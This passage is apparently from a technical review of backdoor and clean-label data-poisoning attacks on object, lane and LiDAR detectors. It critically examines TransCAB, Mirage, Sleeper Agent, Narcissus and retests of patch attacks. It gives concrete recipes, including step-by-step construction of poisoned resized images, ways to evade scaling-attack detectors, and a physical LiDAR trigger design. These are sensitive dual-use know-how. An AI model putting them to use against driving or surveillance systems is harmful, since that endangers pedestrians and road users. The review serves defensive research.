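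The objective is the sum of two distances, one between the poisoned and original large images and one between the shrunken image and its target. A solver can therefore increase one distance to reduce the other, whereas the constrained version guarantees that the shrunken image stays close to its target.

To build the poisoned images for each direction of attack, they chose 100 left-bend and 100 right-bend images from the 3,626 training images of TuSimple, a public lane dataset. They then measured the angle between the correct and predicted directions of travel on 50 test images with cones. Clean models were off by 0.7 to 4.3 degrees, and the four backdoored models by 21 to 35 degrees. The backdoored models' error on images without cones stayed almost the same. In a road test, a backdoored model on a small unmanned vehicle classified a right turn as a left turn, and the vehicle hit roadside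 trees.

The angles are better evidence than the paper's headline success rate of about 96%. In an appendix, Han and colleagues report that a conventional success rate is very low for every model. They say this is because the formula counts all the lane boundaries, while the attack moves only those of the car's own lane. They don't explain how the 96% relates to that calculation.

The poisoned images for UltraFast, one of the four models, may have been easier to spot than the others, a possibility that Han and colleagues don't discuss. UltraFast shrinks images with the bilinear function of Pillow, another image library. When Quiring, Müller and Rieck selected scaling functions that are open to attack, the only one they included from Pillow was nearest-neighbour scaling. The bilinear function takes more pixels into account, so an attacker can still force a chosen small picture but must change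 the large one more.

### A person who exists only after resizing

An attacker can hide a completely different road in a lane detector's training image because they want the whole annotation to be wrong. An object detector's image usually has several boxes, and the attacker wants only one object to conflict with them. *TransCAB* solves this problem. Ma and colleagues first released the paper in 2022 as *MACAB*, the title cited in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), and revised it in 2023.

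The trigger is an ordinary blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it. The same shirt in yellow, red or black is not a trigger. For the disappearance attack, which the paper calls cloaking, the attacker prepares each poisoned image like this:

1. Photograph a scene that includes someone in the blue shirt, along with other people and objects. Shrink the photograph to the network's input size. This is the target *T*.
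2. Make a "clean replica", a large picture of the same scene without that person. The attacker can ask the person to step out and take the photograph again. Ma and colleagues used an online tool that erases the person and fills the gap with plausible background.
3. Solve the optimisation problem with the replica as the source *S*. This took about 30 minutes per image on a personal computer.
4. Draw correct boxes around everything visible in the large picture, such as a bicycle and another pedestrian.

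A curator who opens the file sees a bicycle and a pedestrian, each with an accurate box. When the training software shrinks the image, a person in a blue shirt appears where there is no box. The existing boxes still fit because the rest of the scene is the same. Training then treats the new person's region as background, as it would if someone had deleted that person's box.

The misclassification attack changes step 2. The replica has a dining table where the person stood, and the attacker gives the table a box labeled "diningtable". After the image is shrunk, the box surrounds a person.

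### What goes wrong without the replica

Ma and colleagues tested how much the replica matters by hiding the same target pictures in random training photographs, each with its own correct boxes. Once the images are shrunk, those boxes lie over an unrelated scene.

This cut the misclassification attack's success rate to almost 0% and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 3%. The attack failed because it requires a "diningtable" box on the person in the shirt, and a box from an unrelated photograph almost never lands there.

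The disappearance attack still worked, but it was less precise. People in the blue shirt vanished about as often as before, because a random box rarely covers them. Random boxes also rarely cover the other people and objects in the hidden scenes, so the network learned from many unboxed bystanders as well. When someone in the trigger shirt appeared in a test video, other people in the frame disappeared too, and in most cases so did objects such as bicycles. Ma and colleagues suggest that bystanders in shirts of the same style but another colour carried part of the trigger. An attacker trying to get one person past a camera would not want this, since an operator might notice other people disappearing at the same time.

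### Twenty images among fourteen thousand

Ma and colleagues combined two editions of PASCAL VOC into a training set of 14,041 images with 20 classes. They measured accuracy on 2,510 clean VOC images. To measure attack success, they used 16 videos (10,798 frames) of people in T-shirts, covering six types of scene with varied lighting, distance and angle. An attack succeeds on a frame if the detector fails to report the person in the blue shirt.

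With only 20 poisoned images, a poison rate of 0.14%, the backdoor could hide the person in more than 80% of frames on YOLOv4. The result depended heavily on which 20 images were used. Ten models were each trained with a different random set of 20, but the paper reports success rates for only two of them, 94.26% and 58.99%. It doesn't give the average either, so it is hard to say what success rate an attacker who picked images at random should expect.

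They attribute the gap to two differences between the sets. The weaker set had more people with their backs to the camera, which hides the bear, and its images covered the scenes less evenly. The counts per scene were 8, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 0 in the weaker set and 3, 5, 1, 7, 3 and 1 in the stronger one. The stronger set is only slightly more even, so the bear's visibility, or the one scene missing from the weaker set, may matter more than balance.

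Ma and colleagues then chose three sets by rule, mostly front-facing and evenly covering the scenes, which scored 89.95%, 94.26% and 90.83% on average. The second score is identical to that of the lucky random set. If it is the same model, only two of the three results are new. Each set also did poorly on at least one video, with lows of 51.93%, 61.87% and 65.02%.

### Did the test videos show the same places?

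The poisoned images and the test videos each come from six scenes, and Ma and colleagues never state that the two groups are separate. Their public dataset has about 11,350 frames, of which roughly 550 remain after removing the test frames, so the poisoned images could well be different frames from the same places, with the same volunteers. A detector might then learn to ignore the shirt on particular people in a particular car park, which is easier than learning to ignore it anywhere.

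Ma and colleagues worked out the rule for choosing images by comparing two models on the 16 videos, then tested it on the same videos. Covering every scene evenly may therefore help because those are the scenes in the test. A test in new places, with new people in the shirt, would settle this.

They also report no miss rate for a clean detector on these videos. Every detector misses some people who are far away or partly hidden, and these misses count as attack successes. The gap between 59% and 94% on the same videos shows that the poisoned images matter a great deal, but we don't know how much of the 59% comes from ordinary misses.

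### Moving the same images to another detector

The abstract describes the poisoned images as transferable between detectors. The optimisation never involves a detector, so no image is tied to a particular one. Testing transfer means checking whether a different network with the same input size learns the backdoor from the same few examples.

| Input size | Detector | Poisoned images | Success rate (%) |
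|---|---|---|---|
| 416 × 416 | YOLOv4 | 0.14% | 91.59 |
| 416 × 416 | YOLOv3 | the same images | 86.41 |
| 512 × 512 | YOLOv4 | 0.14% | 95.19 |
| 512 × 512 | CenterNet | the same images | 36.08 |
| 512 × 512 | CenterNet | 0.2%, random | 74.20 |
| 512 × 512 | CenterNet | 0.2%, chosen by rule | 83.61 |
| 512 × 512 | YOLOv4 | the same images as the row above | 99.02 |
| 512 × 512 | CenterNet | 0.5%, random | 98.34 |
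| 512 × 512 | YOLOv4 | the same images as the row above | 98.22 |

CenterNet, an anchor-free detector, needed more poisoned images. The attack hid the person in about a third of frames with twenty poisoned images and in nearly all frames with about seventy. The abstract's claim of more than 90% success on all four detectors at a poison rate of 0.14% is therefore wrong for CenterNet.

### Why turning a person into a table was harder

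For misclassification, Faster R-CNN reached about 93% with 20 poisoned images. YOLOv4 and CenterNet, both one-stage detectors, needed a higher poison rate, and CenterNet was still below 80% at a rate of 0.5%.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to how the detectors choose training examples. In the disappearance attack, the hidden person supplies background examples, and one-stage detectors train on very many of those. In the misclassification attack, the person lies inside a box, so the detector can learn the label "dining table" only from the few object examples. Faster R-CNN samples objects and background more evenly, which gives each mislabelled person more weight.

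The number of examples per object probably matters too. A single mislabelled person can give Faster R-CNN's second stage many object examples, but it gives YOLOv3 only one matched prior. No experiment tests either explanation by varying the sampling while keeping the detector the same.

Some developers might be protected from this attack without knowing it. If their training software rescales the original large files by random amounts, the sampling points move and the hidden person should usually fail to appear. Ma and colleagues used standard data augmentation, which randomly flips, recolours and rescales the training images, including with a variable aspect ratio. Their high success rates suggest that the images were resized to the fixed input size first, but they don't describe the order.

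### A detector for scaling attacks, tried on 68 images

*Decamouflage* (2020) is a set of three tests for detecting image-scaling attacks. The first shrinks an image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original, since an attack image shows a different picture once shrunk and enlarging it does not bring the original back. The second compares the image with a filtered copy. The third counts bright spots in the image's frequency spectrum, because an attacker's evenly spaced pixels form a regular pattern.

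Ma and colleagues ran these tests on 34 attack images and 34 benign ones. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Test | Attack images accepted | Benign images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink and enlarge, mean squared error, stricter threshold | 13 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| Shrink and enlarge, mean squared error, looser threshold | 15 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Shrink and enlarge, structural similarity | 26 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
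| Filter, either measure | 34 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Spots in the frequency spectrum | 10 of 34 | 19 of 34 |

The paper concludes that detecting the hidden picture doesn't work, and attributes this to the clean replica. The large picture and the hidden one are the same except where the person stands, so the comparison finds little difference. This explains the filter test's poor results well.

The shrink-and-enlarge test did better than their conclusion suggests. With the looser threshold it caught 19 of 34 attack images and raised no false alarms on 34 benign ones. At that rate it would catch about eleven of an attacker's twenty images, enough for a developer to know that somebody had tampered with the data. But 34 benign images are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Zero false alarms in 34 images is compatible with a true rate of almost 9%, or more than a thousand false alarms in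 a training set of 14,041.

The high rejection rate in the last row may also be misleading. Ma and colleagues attribute it to the erasing tool, which had altered the benign images too. Those benign images seem to have been the replicas themselves, so the rate may differ for untouched photographs.

Quiring, Müller and Rieck found that most older methods for detecting scaling attacks, including those from *Decamouflage*, were no better than guessing when the attack hid only a small black square. Their own method looks for the peaks that a scaling attack leaves at frequencies the defender can calculate from the image size and the input size. It reached 89.81% accuracy with a false-alarm rate near 1%, which means it caught about 81% of attack images. On the *TransCAB* training set, it would catch about 16 of the 20 poisoned images and raise about 150 false alarms for someone to check by hand.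 It may do better there because a hidden person changes more pixels than a small square, though neither team tested this. Quiring, Müller and Rieck also found that an attacker who knows about the frequency test can evade it.

### Two easy ways to prevent it

A developer can also stop the hidden picture from appearing, without finding out which images contain one. Ma and colleagues suggest two ways.

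One defense is to train at an unusual input size that an attacker wouldn't think to include. An image made for 416 × 416 generally has no effect at, say, 448 × 448. But Ma and colleagues note that YOLOv4 has only three common sizes, so an attacker could make a set of 20 images for each and poison about 60 in all. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) describes a way to hide several target pictures in one 1,024 × 1,024 image, with each picture appearing at a different output size, so the attacker may not need the extra images.

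The other is to resize each image to a random intermediate size before the final resize, so the attacker can't predict which pixels the first step will keep. Ma and colleagues warn against intermediate sizes that are whole multiples of the final size, because the hidden picture may survive those in a few cases. They report that experiments confirmed the method but give no figures.

Changing the scaling function deals with the cause more directly, and area scaling is already available in common libraries. The choice of function matters. Xiao and colleagues suggested in 2017 that bicubic scaling would be less vulnerable, but their 2019 paper reported successful attacks on it. Three of the four lane detectors that Han and colleagues backdoored used bicubic scaling. Quiring and colleagues also propose replacing the few pixels that the scaling function uses with values from their neighbours. Han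 and colleagues tried a median filter of this kind and still found the cones in the restored picture, but they show only one example.

### Is it still a clean annotation?

Han and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations become wrong once the software shrinks the image, and that a defender could find the poisoned samples by looking at the shrunken versions. They argue that this seldom happens, because annotation companies work on the original files and resizing happens inside the training program. That is a fair description of a contractor's job, but a developer who runs the training can save the shrunken images, draw the boxes on them, and see that the person in the blue shirt has no box. With only 20 such images among 14,041, though, checking a few samples would almost certainly miss them.

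The *TransCAB* annotations are therefore correct for the images the annotator sees but wrong for the shrunken images the network trains on, which contain people in the shirt without boxes. This makes the backdoor easier to explain than one planted with scattered patches.

The two kinds of attack also need different fixes. Switching to area scaling keeps the hidden person from reaching the network, so the picture no longer conflicts with the boxes. The same switch would not remove a visible patch on a wall, which remains at every size and still has a correct label.

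## Can correct labels teach a detector to mistake one class for another?

*TransCAB* made a detector report a person as a dining table, but it used a label that was false for the resized image. An attacker has fewer options if the boxes must stay correct at every image size. To make a detector report pedestrians as cars, they can put a trigger on correctly labelled cars and hope that the network learns to treat the trigger as evidence of a car. When the trigger later appears on a pedestrian, it has to outweigh the pedestrian's own features.

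Cheng and colleagues prepared their generation attack in the same way, but they tested the patch on empty ground, where it has no competition.

### The car already explains its label

Under the usual log-loss, a training example's gradient on the "car" score is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network gives ordinary cars a "car" probability of 0.98. A patched car labelled "car" then leaves a gap of 0.02, so the network learns almost nothing from the patch. If an attacker instead patches a pedestrian and changes its label to "car", the network might give it a "car" probability of 0.02, leaving a gap of 0.98, which is 49 times as large.

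A correct "car" label also trains the network to give the region a low pedestrian score. This also has little effect, because a car that the network recognises already has a pedestrian score near zero.

The network should rely more on the patch early in training, when it can't yet recognise cars, but experiments on classifiers suggest that this isn't enough for the attack to work. In *COMBAT*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues tested BadNets, the original patch attack, with correct labels on CIFAR-10. They put the patch on 5% of the training images, half of the target class, and the attack worked on only 5.5% of triggered test images. With false labels, attacks of this kind succeed almost every time.

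Making a detector mistake a pedestrian for a car also takes two changes at once, removing the pedestrian's box and adding a car's box in its place. Many detectors score each class independently, so a patch that only raised the "car" score could add a car box without removing the pedestrian's.

### How attacks on classifiers get round this

Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019) introduced clean-label backdoors for classifiers. They made target-class images harder to recognise by weakening their natural features, either with small adversarial changes to the pixels or by blending images with a generative network, and then stamped the patch on top. If this cuts the probability in the example above from 0.98 to 0.30, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.70, and the model can easily close it by learning the patch. In the comparison by Huynh and colleagues, this attack succeeded 65.7% of the time at the same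 5% poison rate.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) keeps the trigger out of the training data altogether. The attacker takes a picture from the class they want to disguise, with the trigger on it, and a picture from the target class. They then adjust the second picture until the network's internal features for the two nearly coincide, which is why researchers call the method feature collision:

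minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(s)‖² with every pixel change in δ below a small limit

Here *f* is the part of the network that extracts features, *x* is the target-class picture and *s* is the picture with the trigger. If *s* is a patched pedestrian and *x* is a car, the altered picture still looks like a car and has the label "car". Training on it teaches the network to associate the features of a patched pedestrian with the label "car". The attacker must know *f* approximately, so the method suits attacks on victims who start from a public pretrained network.

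*Sleeper Agent* (Souri and colleagues, 2021) adapts the idea to networks trained from scratch. It chooses pixel changes so that the resulting weight updates point in the same direction as those that would teach the misclassification directly.

*Narcissus* (Zeng and colleagues) strengthens the trigger instead of weakening the picture's own features. The attacker trains a surrogate model to stand in for the victim's and optimises a single pattern to raise the surrogate's score for the target class. The pattern carries features that networks already associate with that class, so the victim's network should learn it easily.

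A pattern like this may also fool a network that nobody has poisoned. Huynh and colleagues train a trigger generator and a surrogate in turns. The surrogate learns from images carrying the generator's current triggers, and the generator then adjusts its triggers to work better on that surrogate. When they rewarded only attack success and small changes, the generator drifted towards noise that caused errors without any poisoning, which they regarded as defeating the purpose of a backdoor. They therefore added a loss term that penalises the generator whenever a separate clean classifier gets a triggered image wrong. With that term, the attack's success rate was 97.7% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on ten ImageNet classes, and no pixel changed by more than 10 of 255 brightness levels before a final blur.

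### Sunglasses, tennis balls and checkerboards

Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) used ordinary objects as triggers in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*. In one task, they tried to make a face recognition system identify a person wearing sunglasses as a chosen target person. The simplest approach, adding correctly labelled photographs of the target wearing the sunglasses to the training data, had a success rate of 0% for four of five pairs of people. For the fifth pair, the success rate was 35% when those photographs made up 5% of the target's training images, and 81.5% when they made up 10%.

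With that fifth pair, the trigger worked 26% of the time even when Dao and colleagues added no sunglasses photographs. They suspect that the target person's own glasses looked similar. Without the test on an unpoisoned model, the whole 35% would have seemed to come from the backdoor.

Dao and colleagues' stronger attack uses the gradient-matching method from *Sleeper Agent*. It alters photographs of the target person that contain no sunglasses, and it assumes that the attacker knows the victim's architecture. Under the looser of two limits on the pixel changes, it succeeded 85% to 100% of the time on all five pairs. The same method under the same limit succeeded only 5% to 36% of the time when the trigger was a tennis ball and the aim was to make a classifier mistake cats for other animals. Dao and colleagues think this is probably because sunglasses cover the eyes and nose, which a face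 recogniser depends on, whereas a tennis ball leaves most of the cat in view. If so, a trigger works better when it also hides the features that identify the original class.

They also found that unintended objects and people could set off the backdoor, which would make the attack easier to notice.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, do without a surrogate. They look for the pattern that stands out most from the ordinary variation in photographs, by solving

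maximise δᵀΣ⁻¹δ with every entry of δ between −1 and 1

where δ is the pattern and Σ is the covariance of natural images, meaning how much pixels vary and how they vary together. The expression is large when δ points in a direction in which natural images hardly vary. The attacker doesn't measure Σ. Yang and colleagues assume instead that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, and they use the same value in all three colour channels. The expression then becomes a weighted sum of the squared pixel values of the pattern and the squared differences between neighbours. A squared difference can be at most 4, when one pixel is +1 and its neighbour is −1, and only a checkerboard of single pixels achieves this everywhere.

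The mathematics gives the most conspicuous pattern under these assumptions, but only experiments can show whether a network will associate it with the target class. On CIFAR-10, the network learned that association, and the attack succeeded 95.7% of the time with only 20 altered images.

### From a whole picture to one object

These methods don't carry over directly to detectors. Narcissus and Checkerboard spread their pattern over the whole picture, which works when the picture has one label. A street scene has cars, pedestrians and background, so a pattern over all of it would accompany every label. The attacker would have to confine it to the boxes of the target class. Resizing would probably also destroy a checkerboard of single pixels, since area scaling averages its light and dark pixels to grey.

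*Mirage*, by Ziba Parsons and Ang Li, adapts the approach of Narcissus to detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes around groups of points from LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and records a point in space wherever one bounces back. The paper names Cheng and colleagues' attack as the closest earlier work on camera images and describes it as aligning the features of poisoned images with those of the target class under a feature-collision objective. That description fits something like Hidden Trigger, but Cheng and colleagues only paste fixed patches and optimise no features.

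### How Mirage builds its trigger

The attack has the same structure as a clean-label attack on images. The attacker attaches a cluster of points to some cars in the training scans and leaves the "car" labels alone. At test time, they put the cluster on a pedestrian or a cyclist, and the detector should report a car.

The surrogate is 3DSSD, a detector that works directly on individual points. Most LiDAR detectors first sort the points into cells, which gives the attacker no useful gradient for moving a point. Parsons and Li trained 3DSSD on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and then on car examples from KITTI, which they also used to train the victim. They gave it a single class, so it only has to tell cars from everything else, and then froze its weights.

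The trigger starts as 250 points scattered at random in a sphere with a radius of one metre. Each point has a position and a reflected intensity, and the optimisation moves the positions only. For each scan, the attacker inserts the cluster, runs the surrogate and looks at its candidate boxes within 1.5 metres. The loss has three groups of terms:

- **Classification.** This pushes the confidence of the candidate nearest the cluster towards 1, so that the surrogate reports a car there.
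- **Placement.** This pulls the centre of the predicted box towards the centre of the cluster, as seen from above.
- **Proposal density.** This rewards having several candidates near the cluster, so that the detection doesn't rest on a single one.

The weights total 10 for classification, 10 for placement and 1 for proposal density. Parsons and Li deliberately left out any term for box size, so nothing pushes the cluster toward the shape of a car. They made 24 passes over 600 KITTI scans. When they inserted the finished trigger, they copied every point four times with shifts of a few millimetres, which gave 1,000 points. Detectors thin out the points they receive, and the copies make it more likely that some trigger points remain.

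Parsons and Li mainly attacked PointPillars, which divides the ground into small squares and summarises all the points in the column above each one. They started from a fully trained public version and trained it further on KITTI, with the cluster on one car in each of 16 scans, a poison rate of 0.5%.

### Pedestrians and cyclists reported as cars

The test put the cluster on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists, each in a separate scan. A misclassification counted as successful if the detector no longer reported the person but did report a car within three metres of the cluster. Car boxes that overlapped a real car didn't count. If the detector reported neither the person nor such a car, the result was a disappearance.

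As a control, Parsons and Li repeated the whole procedure with a sphere of 250 random, unoptimised points. They also attacked SECOND, a detector that sorts points into small three-dimensional cells. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which are points of mAP.

| Detector | Trigger | Reported as a car | Vanished, no car | Total no longer detected | Change in clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
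| PointPillars | Unoptimised sphere | 42.0 | 58.0 | 100.0 | −7.7 |
| PointPillars | Mirage | 73.0 | 26.0 | 99.0 | −6.1 |
| SECOND | Unoptimised sphere | 56.5 | 27.5 | 84.0 | −6.0 |
| SECOND | Mirage | 47.5 | 27.0 | 74.5 | −5.3 |

On PointPillars, optimising the points raised the misclassification rate from 42% to 73%. The detector classified cyclists as cars 83% of the time and pedestrians as cars 63% of the time. Parsons and Li attribute the difference to pedestrians returning few points, which gives less support for a car box.

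With both clusters, though, the detector missed nearly everyone. The optimisation changed what the detector reported in place of a person but had no visible effect on whether it still found them.

### Would an unpoisoned detector fail too?

If a detector trained on clean scans also misses a pedestrian who carries the cluster, the poisoned scans didn't cause the miss. Cheng and colleagues ran this check for every detector they attacked. Parsons and Li report no test of an unpoisoned detector with the cluster present, and their other results suggest that such a detector would often miss the pedestrian too.

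The PointPillars attack was repeated under 360 combinations of poison rate, sphere radius and point density. In most of them, the share of people no longer detected stayed near its maximum, and it varied much less than the misclassification rate. The lowest poison rate, 0.1%, was three scans. If three poisoned scans cause nearly as many missed detections as several hundred, the detector may miss these people without any poisoning.

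A plausible mechanism is that the attacker's points outnumber the pedestrian's. A distant pedestrian may return only a handful of points, and the attacker adds 1,000 within a couple of metres. PointPillars keeps a limited number of points per column, so the added points could displace the pedestrian's. Any that remain are a small share of the points the network summarises.

A test of trigger shape also suggests that density matters. Parsons and Li optimised a cluster with the proportions of a car, using extra loss terms that favoured car-like boxes. With this cluster, the detector mistook people for cars 26% of the time, against 61% for the sphere in the same test, and it still detected more than half of them correctly. The cluster's points were spread over a larger volume than the sphere's. Added points therefore hide a person when they are packed tightly around them, but not always when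 they are spread out.

The cars that appear may not require a poisoned detector either. Mirage optimises the cluster to make a clean car detector report a car, and it lacks the loss term that Huynh and colleagues added to prevent this. The cluster was bound to have some effect on the unpoisoned 3DSSD, and it may have a similar effect on an unpoisoned PointPillars.

Still, some of the 73% is probably learned, but nobody can say how much without the missing test. Parsons and Li report that misclassification rises with the poison rate until that rate reaches around 5% to 10%, then levels off, with a peak of 83%. A pure evasion attack, which works on any detector without tampering with its training, wouldn't depend on the poison rate.

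If the cluster works on clean detectors, a developer gains no protection from inspecting the training data, because the attacker doesn't need to touch it. If it works only after poisoning, then 16 correctly labelled cars were enough to change a detector that had already finished its training, which would be remarkable for a class as common as "car".

### The cost to ordinary accuracy

The poisoned detector's mAP on clean scans was 57.5, compared with 63.6 for the public version, though the abstract describes its accuracy as close to that of benign models. The loss was 6.1 points, while the largest loss in Cheng and colleagues' main experiments was 0.9 points.

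Parsons and Li argue that the extra round of training caused essentially all of the drop, since the detector poisoned with the random sphere lost even more. But both detectors were trained on poisoned data, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the poison from that of the extra training. It shows only that the optimised cluster did no more harm than the random sphere. The right baseline would be the public version trained further on clean scans with the same schedule. Running that detector on scans with the cluster would also settle the question about disappearance.

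### One training run per result

Every figure in the table comes from one training run. Sampling error alone, with 200 test objects, gives the misclassification rates for PointPillars a margin of six or seven points either way. The 31-point gap between the two triggers is well outside that margin.

Variation between training runs is harder to judge. The shape test used the same number of points and the same density as the main experiment, but its poison rate was 2%, four times as high. A higher poison rate should help the attacker, yet the sphere made the detector mistake 61% of people for cars, compared with 73% in the main experiment. If the two runs differ in nothing else, results can vary by about twelve points between runs. Variation of that size would still leave the optimised cluster with a clear advantage on PointPillars, but would make the nine-point gap on SECOND uninterpretable.

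### Weaker results on SECOND

The random sphere outperformed the optimised one on SECOND, 56.5% to 47.5%, and also made more people disappear from the output. Parsons and Li had made the attack easier on this detector by raising the poison rate to 10%, enlarging the sphere to a radius of 1.25 metres and inserting 1,500 points. They also counted a car up to five metres from the cluster as a success, and required a closer fit before a detected person counted as still detected. Five metres is longer than most cars, so a missing pedestrian with a phantom car that far away is better described as a disappearance plus a generation than as one object mistaken for another.

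The results so far count any box with a confidence of at least 0.1. When Parsons and Li raised the threshold to 0.5, the random sphere's rate on SECOND fell to 8.0% and the optimised cluster's to 25.5%. They take this as the real benefit of optimisation, because the phantom cars it produces get higher confidence scores. The two numbers support that reading, but even the optimised attack fails about three times in four on SECOND at the stricter threshold. They note that raising the threshold on PointPillars also turns misclassifications into disappearances, so the 73% depends on the low threshold too.

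### Could anybody build the cluster?

Parsons and Li added the points to recorded scans with software and never put an object in front of a sensor. They argue that an attacker could build the trigger from small chrome spheres, which reflect 90% or more of the laser light, mounted on struts thinner than two millimetres and coated to absorb infrared. A pedestrian could wear the trigger as a backpack, and a cyclist could fix it to the rear rack.

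The device they illustrate has 30 reflectors, is about 40 centimetres across, and is designed for disappearance. The cluster behind the 73% result started as a sphere two metres across, and misclassification stayed low in their tests at any width of 1.8 metres or less. So the version that fits on a bicycle is not one that reliably made the detector mistake cyclists for cars. An object two metres wide is also much harder to attach to a parked car without the driver noticing.

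The simulation may also favour the attack. A real sensor returns fewer points from an object the farther away it is, but the procedure adds the same 1,000 points wherever the person stands. It places the cluster at the centre of the object, even inside the body of a car, where a laser could not normally reach it.

The paper is inconsistent about what the attacker can do. In its threat model, the attacker can insert poisoned scans into the training set, but in its conclusion, the attacker can only leave an object where a data-collection vehicle will drive past. The experiment is closer to the threat model, because Parsons and Li optimised the cluster on KITTI training scans and then poisoned 16 of those scans. An attacker who leaves an object in the street would have to design it before the vehicle records any scans.

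### A poisoned message between vehicles

Parsons and Li cite one other clean-label attack on LiDAR detectors, *BadMDA* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025). By their account, it targets vehicles that exchange feature maps, the intermediate results inside their networks, over a radio link so that each can detect objects that only another can see. The attacker controls one of the vehicles and sends crafted feature maps while the victim's detector is adapting to a new domain. The attack changes no annotations, and the backdoor makes the detector miss objects.

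This attacker needs to know the victim's architecture and intermediate representations, which Parsons and Li consider unrealistic for most driving systems. The attack also has an easier goal, which is to make the detector miss an object rather than report it as something else. A reviewer who compared every scan with its boxes could not find the poison, because it arrives in the shared feature maps.

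## Do the attacks hold up under stricter tests and in front of real cameras?

Nearly all the success rates so far come from the researchers who designed the attacks, and software added most of the triggers to the data. In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues retested Cheng and colleagues' scattered-patch disappearance attack with patches scaled to the object, and the attack hid only about a third of the objects.

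### One patch size means one distance

Dunnett and colleagues object that Cheng and colleagues trained and tested with a single patch size. A real sticker gets smaller in the picture as the person wearing it walks away, and so does the person. Take a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels (an invented figure), a ten-centimetre sticker and a pedestrian half a metre wide:

| Distance | Width of sticker (pixels) | Width of pedestrian (pixels) |
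|---|---|---|
| 3.3 m | 30 | 150 |
| 10 m | 10 | 50 |
| 25 m | 4 | 20 |

A test with 30-pixel patches covers only the first row, and at that distance a moving car has almost no time to brake. Cheng and colleagues also tried patches of 20 and 10 pixels, but each time they used the same size in training and testing. In 2023, *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* had already proposed a trigger that varies in size with the object, for the same reason.

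Dunnett and colleagues also criticise earlier work for testing the trigger at only one spot on the object, such as the centre or the top-left corner. Their own COCO test has the same weakness, since it always puts the trigger at the centre. They considered random placement impractical in such crowded pictures.

### The retest on COCO

Dunnett and colleagues attacked three detectors: Faster R-CNN, FCOS (a one-stage detector without anchors) and DINO (a later relative of the transformer-based DETR). Their trigger was a plain blue square. In testing, they made it one tenth as wide as the object's shorter side, up to 24 pixels. They skipped objects with a shorter side under 40 pixels, which would have needed a square smaller than 4 pixels. They put the square on one object at a time and counted a success if the detector no longer reported the object's true class in a box with an IoU of at least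 0.5.

They tested the original attack and their own variant, which scatters background patches of random sizes. Neither attack changes the annotations. For comparison, they ran the label-changing attack of Luo and colleagues, which sets boxes to zero size, and a version that deletes the boxes. All figures are percentages, and each mAP heading includes the clean detector's score.

| Attack | Changes boxes? | ASR, FCOS | ASR, Faster R-CNN | ASR, DINO | mAP, FCOS (39.2) | mAP, Faster R-CNN (37.0) | mAP, DINO (50.4) |
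|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered patches, one size | No | 33.4 | 38.2 | 32.2 | 35.3 | 35.7 | 44.1 |
| Scattered patches, random sizes | No | 55.2 | 61.9 | 79.9 | 35.5 | 35.1 | 38.5 |
| Zero-size boxes (Luo and colleagues) | Yes | 28.7 | 44.4 | 97.9 | 37.6 | 20.4 | 41.6 |
| Boxes deleted | Yes | 35.1 | 39.7 | 97.4 | 37.3 | 36.6 | 38.0 |

Random sizes raised the success rate by 22 points on FCOS, 24 on Faster R-CNN and 48 on DINO. An attacker needs no extra access to randomize sizes, so anyone who had read the criticism could improve the attack this way.

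On DINO, the improvement came with a clean mAP of 38.5, compared with 50.4 for the clean detector. A developer training on COCO would notice the 12-point loss because published scores are available.

Some of DINO's drop in performance may have little to do with background patches, since its score fell by about six points or more under every attack in the retest. The drop makes the 79.9% harder to interpret, because a detector that has become worse at finding objects will also miss more of the patched ones.

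### Fixed patches against scaled ones

In an appendix to the retest, Dunnett and colleagues isolated the effect of patch size by testing the same backdoored detectors twice, once with a patch of fixed size on every object and once with a patch scaled to the object.

| Detector | Patches in training | ASR, fixed test patch | ASR, scaled test patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | One size | 61.8 | 38.2 |
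| Faster R-CNN | Random sizes | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| FCOS | One size | 56.0 | 33.4 |
| FCOS | Random sizes | 53.1 | 55.2 |
| DINO | One size | 50.7 | 32.2 |
| DINO | Random sizes | 78.2 | 79.9 |

Scaling the patch lowered the original recipe's score by 19 to 24 points. Training on random patch sizes removed that loss. On Faster R-CNN and FCOS, this training lowered the score by at most three points when the test patch had a fixed size.

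Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, found the same sensitivity to patch size in a label-changing attack on DETR. They trained with a 50-pixel patch in the corner of the image. The attack succeeded 87% of the time with a patch of that size, about 70% with a 100-pixel patch, and below 10% with a 10-pixel one. They suggest that the network doesn't learn small and large versions of a pattern as one pattern because it processes them at different levels of its features.

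DINO gained 28 points from training on patches of random sizes even when the test patch had a fixed size, so a size mismatch can't explain the gain. The result weakens one possible reason for DETR's resistance to the original attack, that DETR may not assign any prediction to a patch on an empty wall. Like DETR, DINO matches a single prediction to each object, yet it learned the backdoor well from more varied patches.

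### Why 77% became 38%

Faster R-CNN is the only detector that appears in both COCO studies. Cheng and colleagues reported a success rate of 77.0%, while Dunnett and colleagues reported 61.8% with a fixed patch and 38.2% with a scaled one. Scaling the patch therefore accounts for about 24 of the 39 points between 77.0% and 38.2%, and the remaining 15 must come from other differences between the studies or from ordinary variation between training runs.

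| | Cheng and colleagues | Dunnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Random noise | Blue square |
| Size of test patch | Same as in training, at most a fifth of the object's width and height | A tenth of the object's shorter side, from 4 to 24 pixels |
| Position on the object | Centre | Centre |
| Objects counted | Only those the same model finds without the patch | Every object large enough to carry the patch |
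| Poison rate | 10% for YOLO, 100% for DETR and Faster R-CNN | "Default" rates of the original papers |
| Patched images tested on a clean model | Yes | Not reported |

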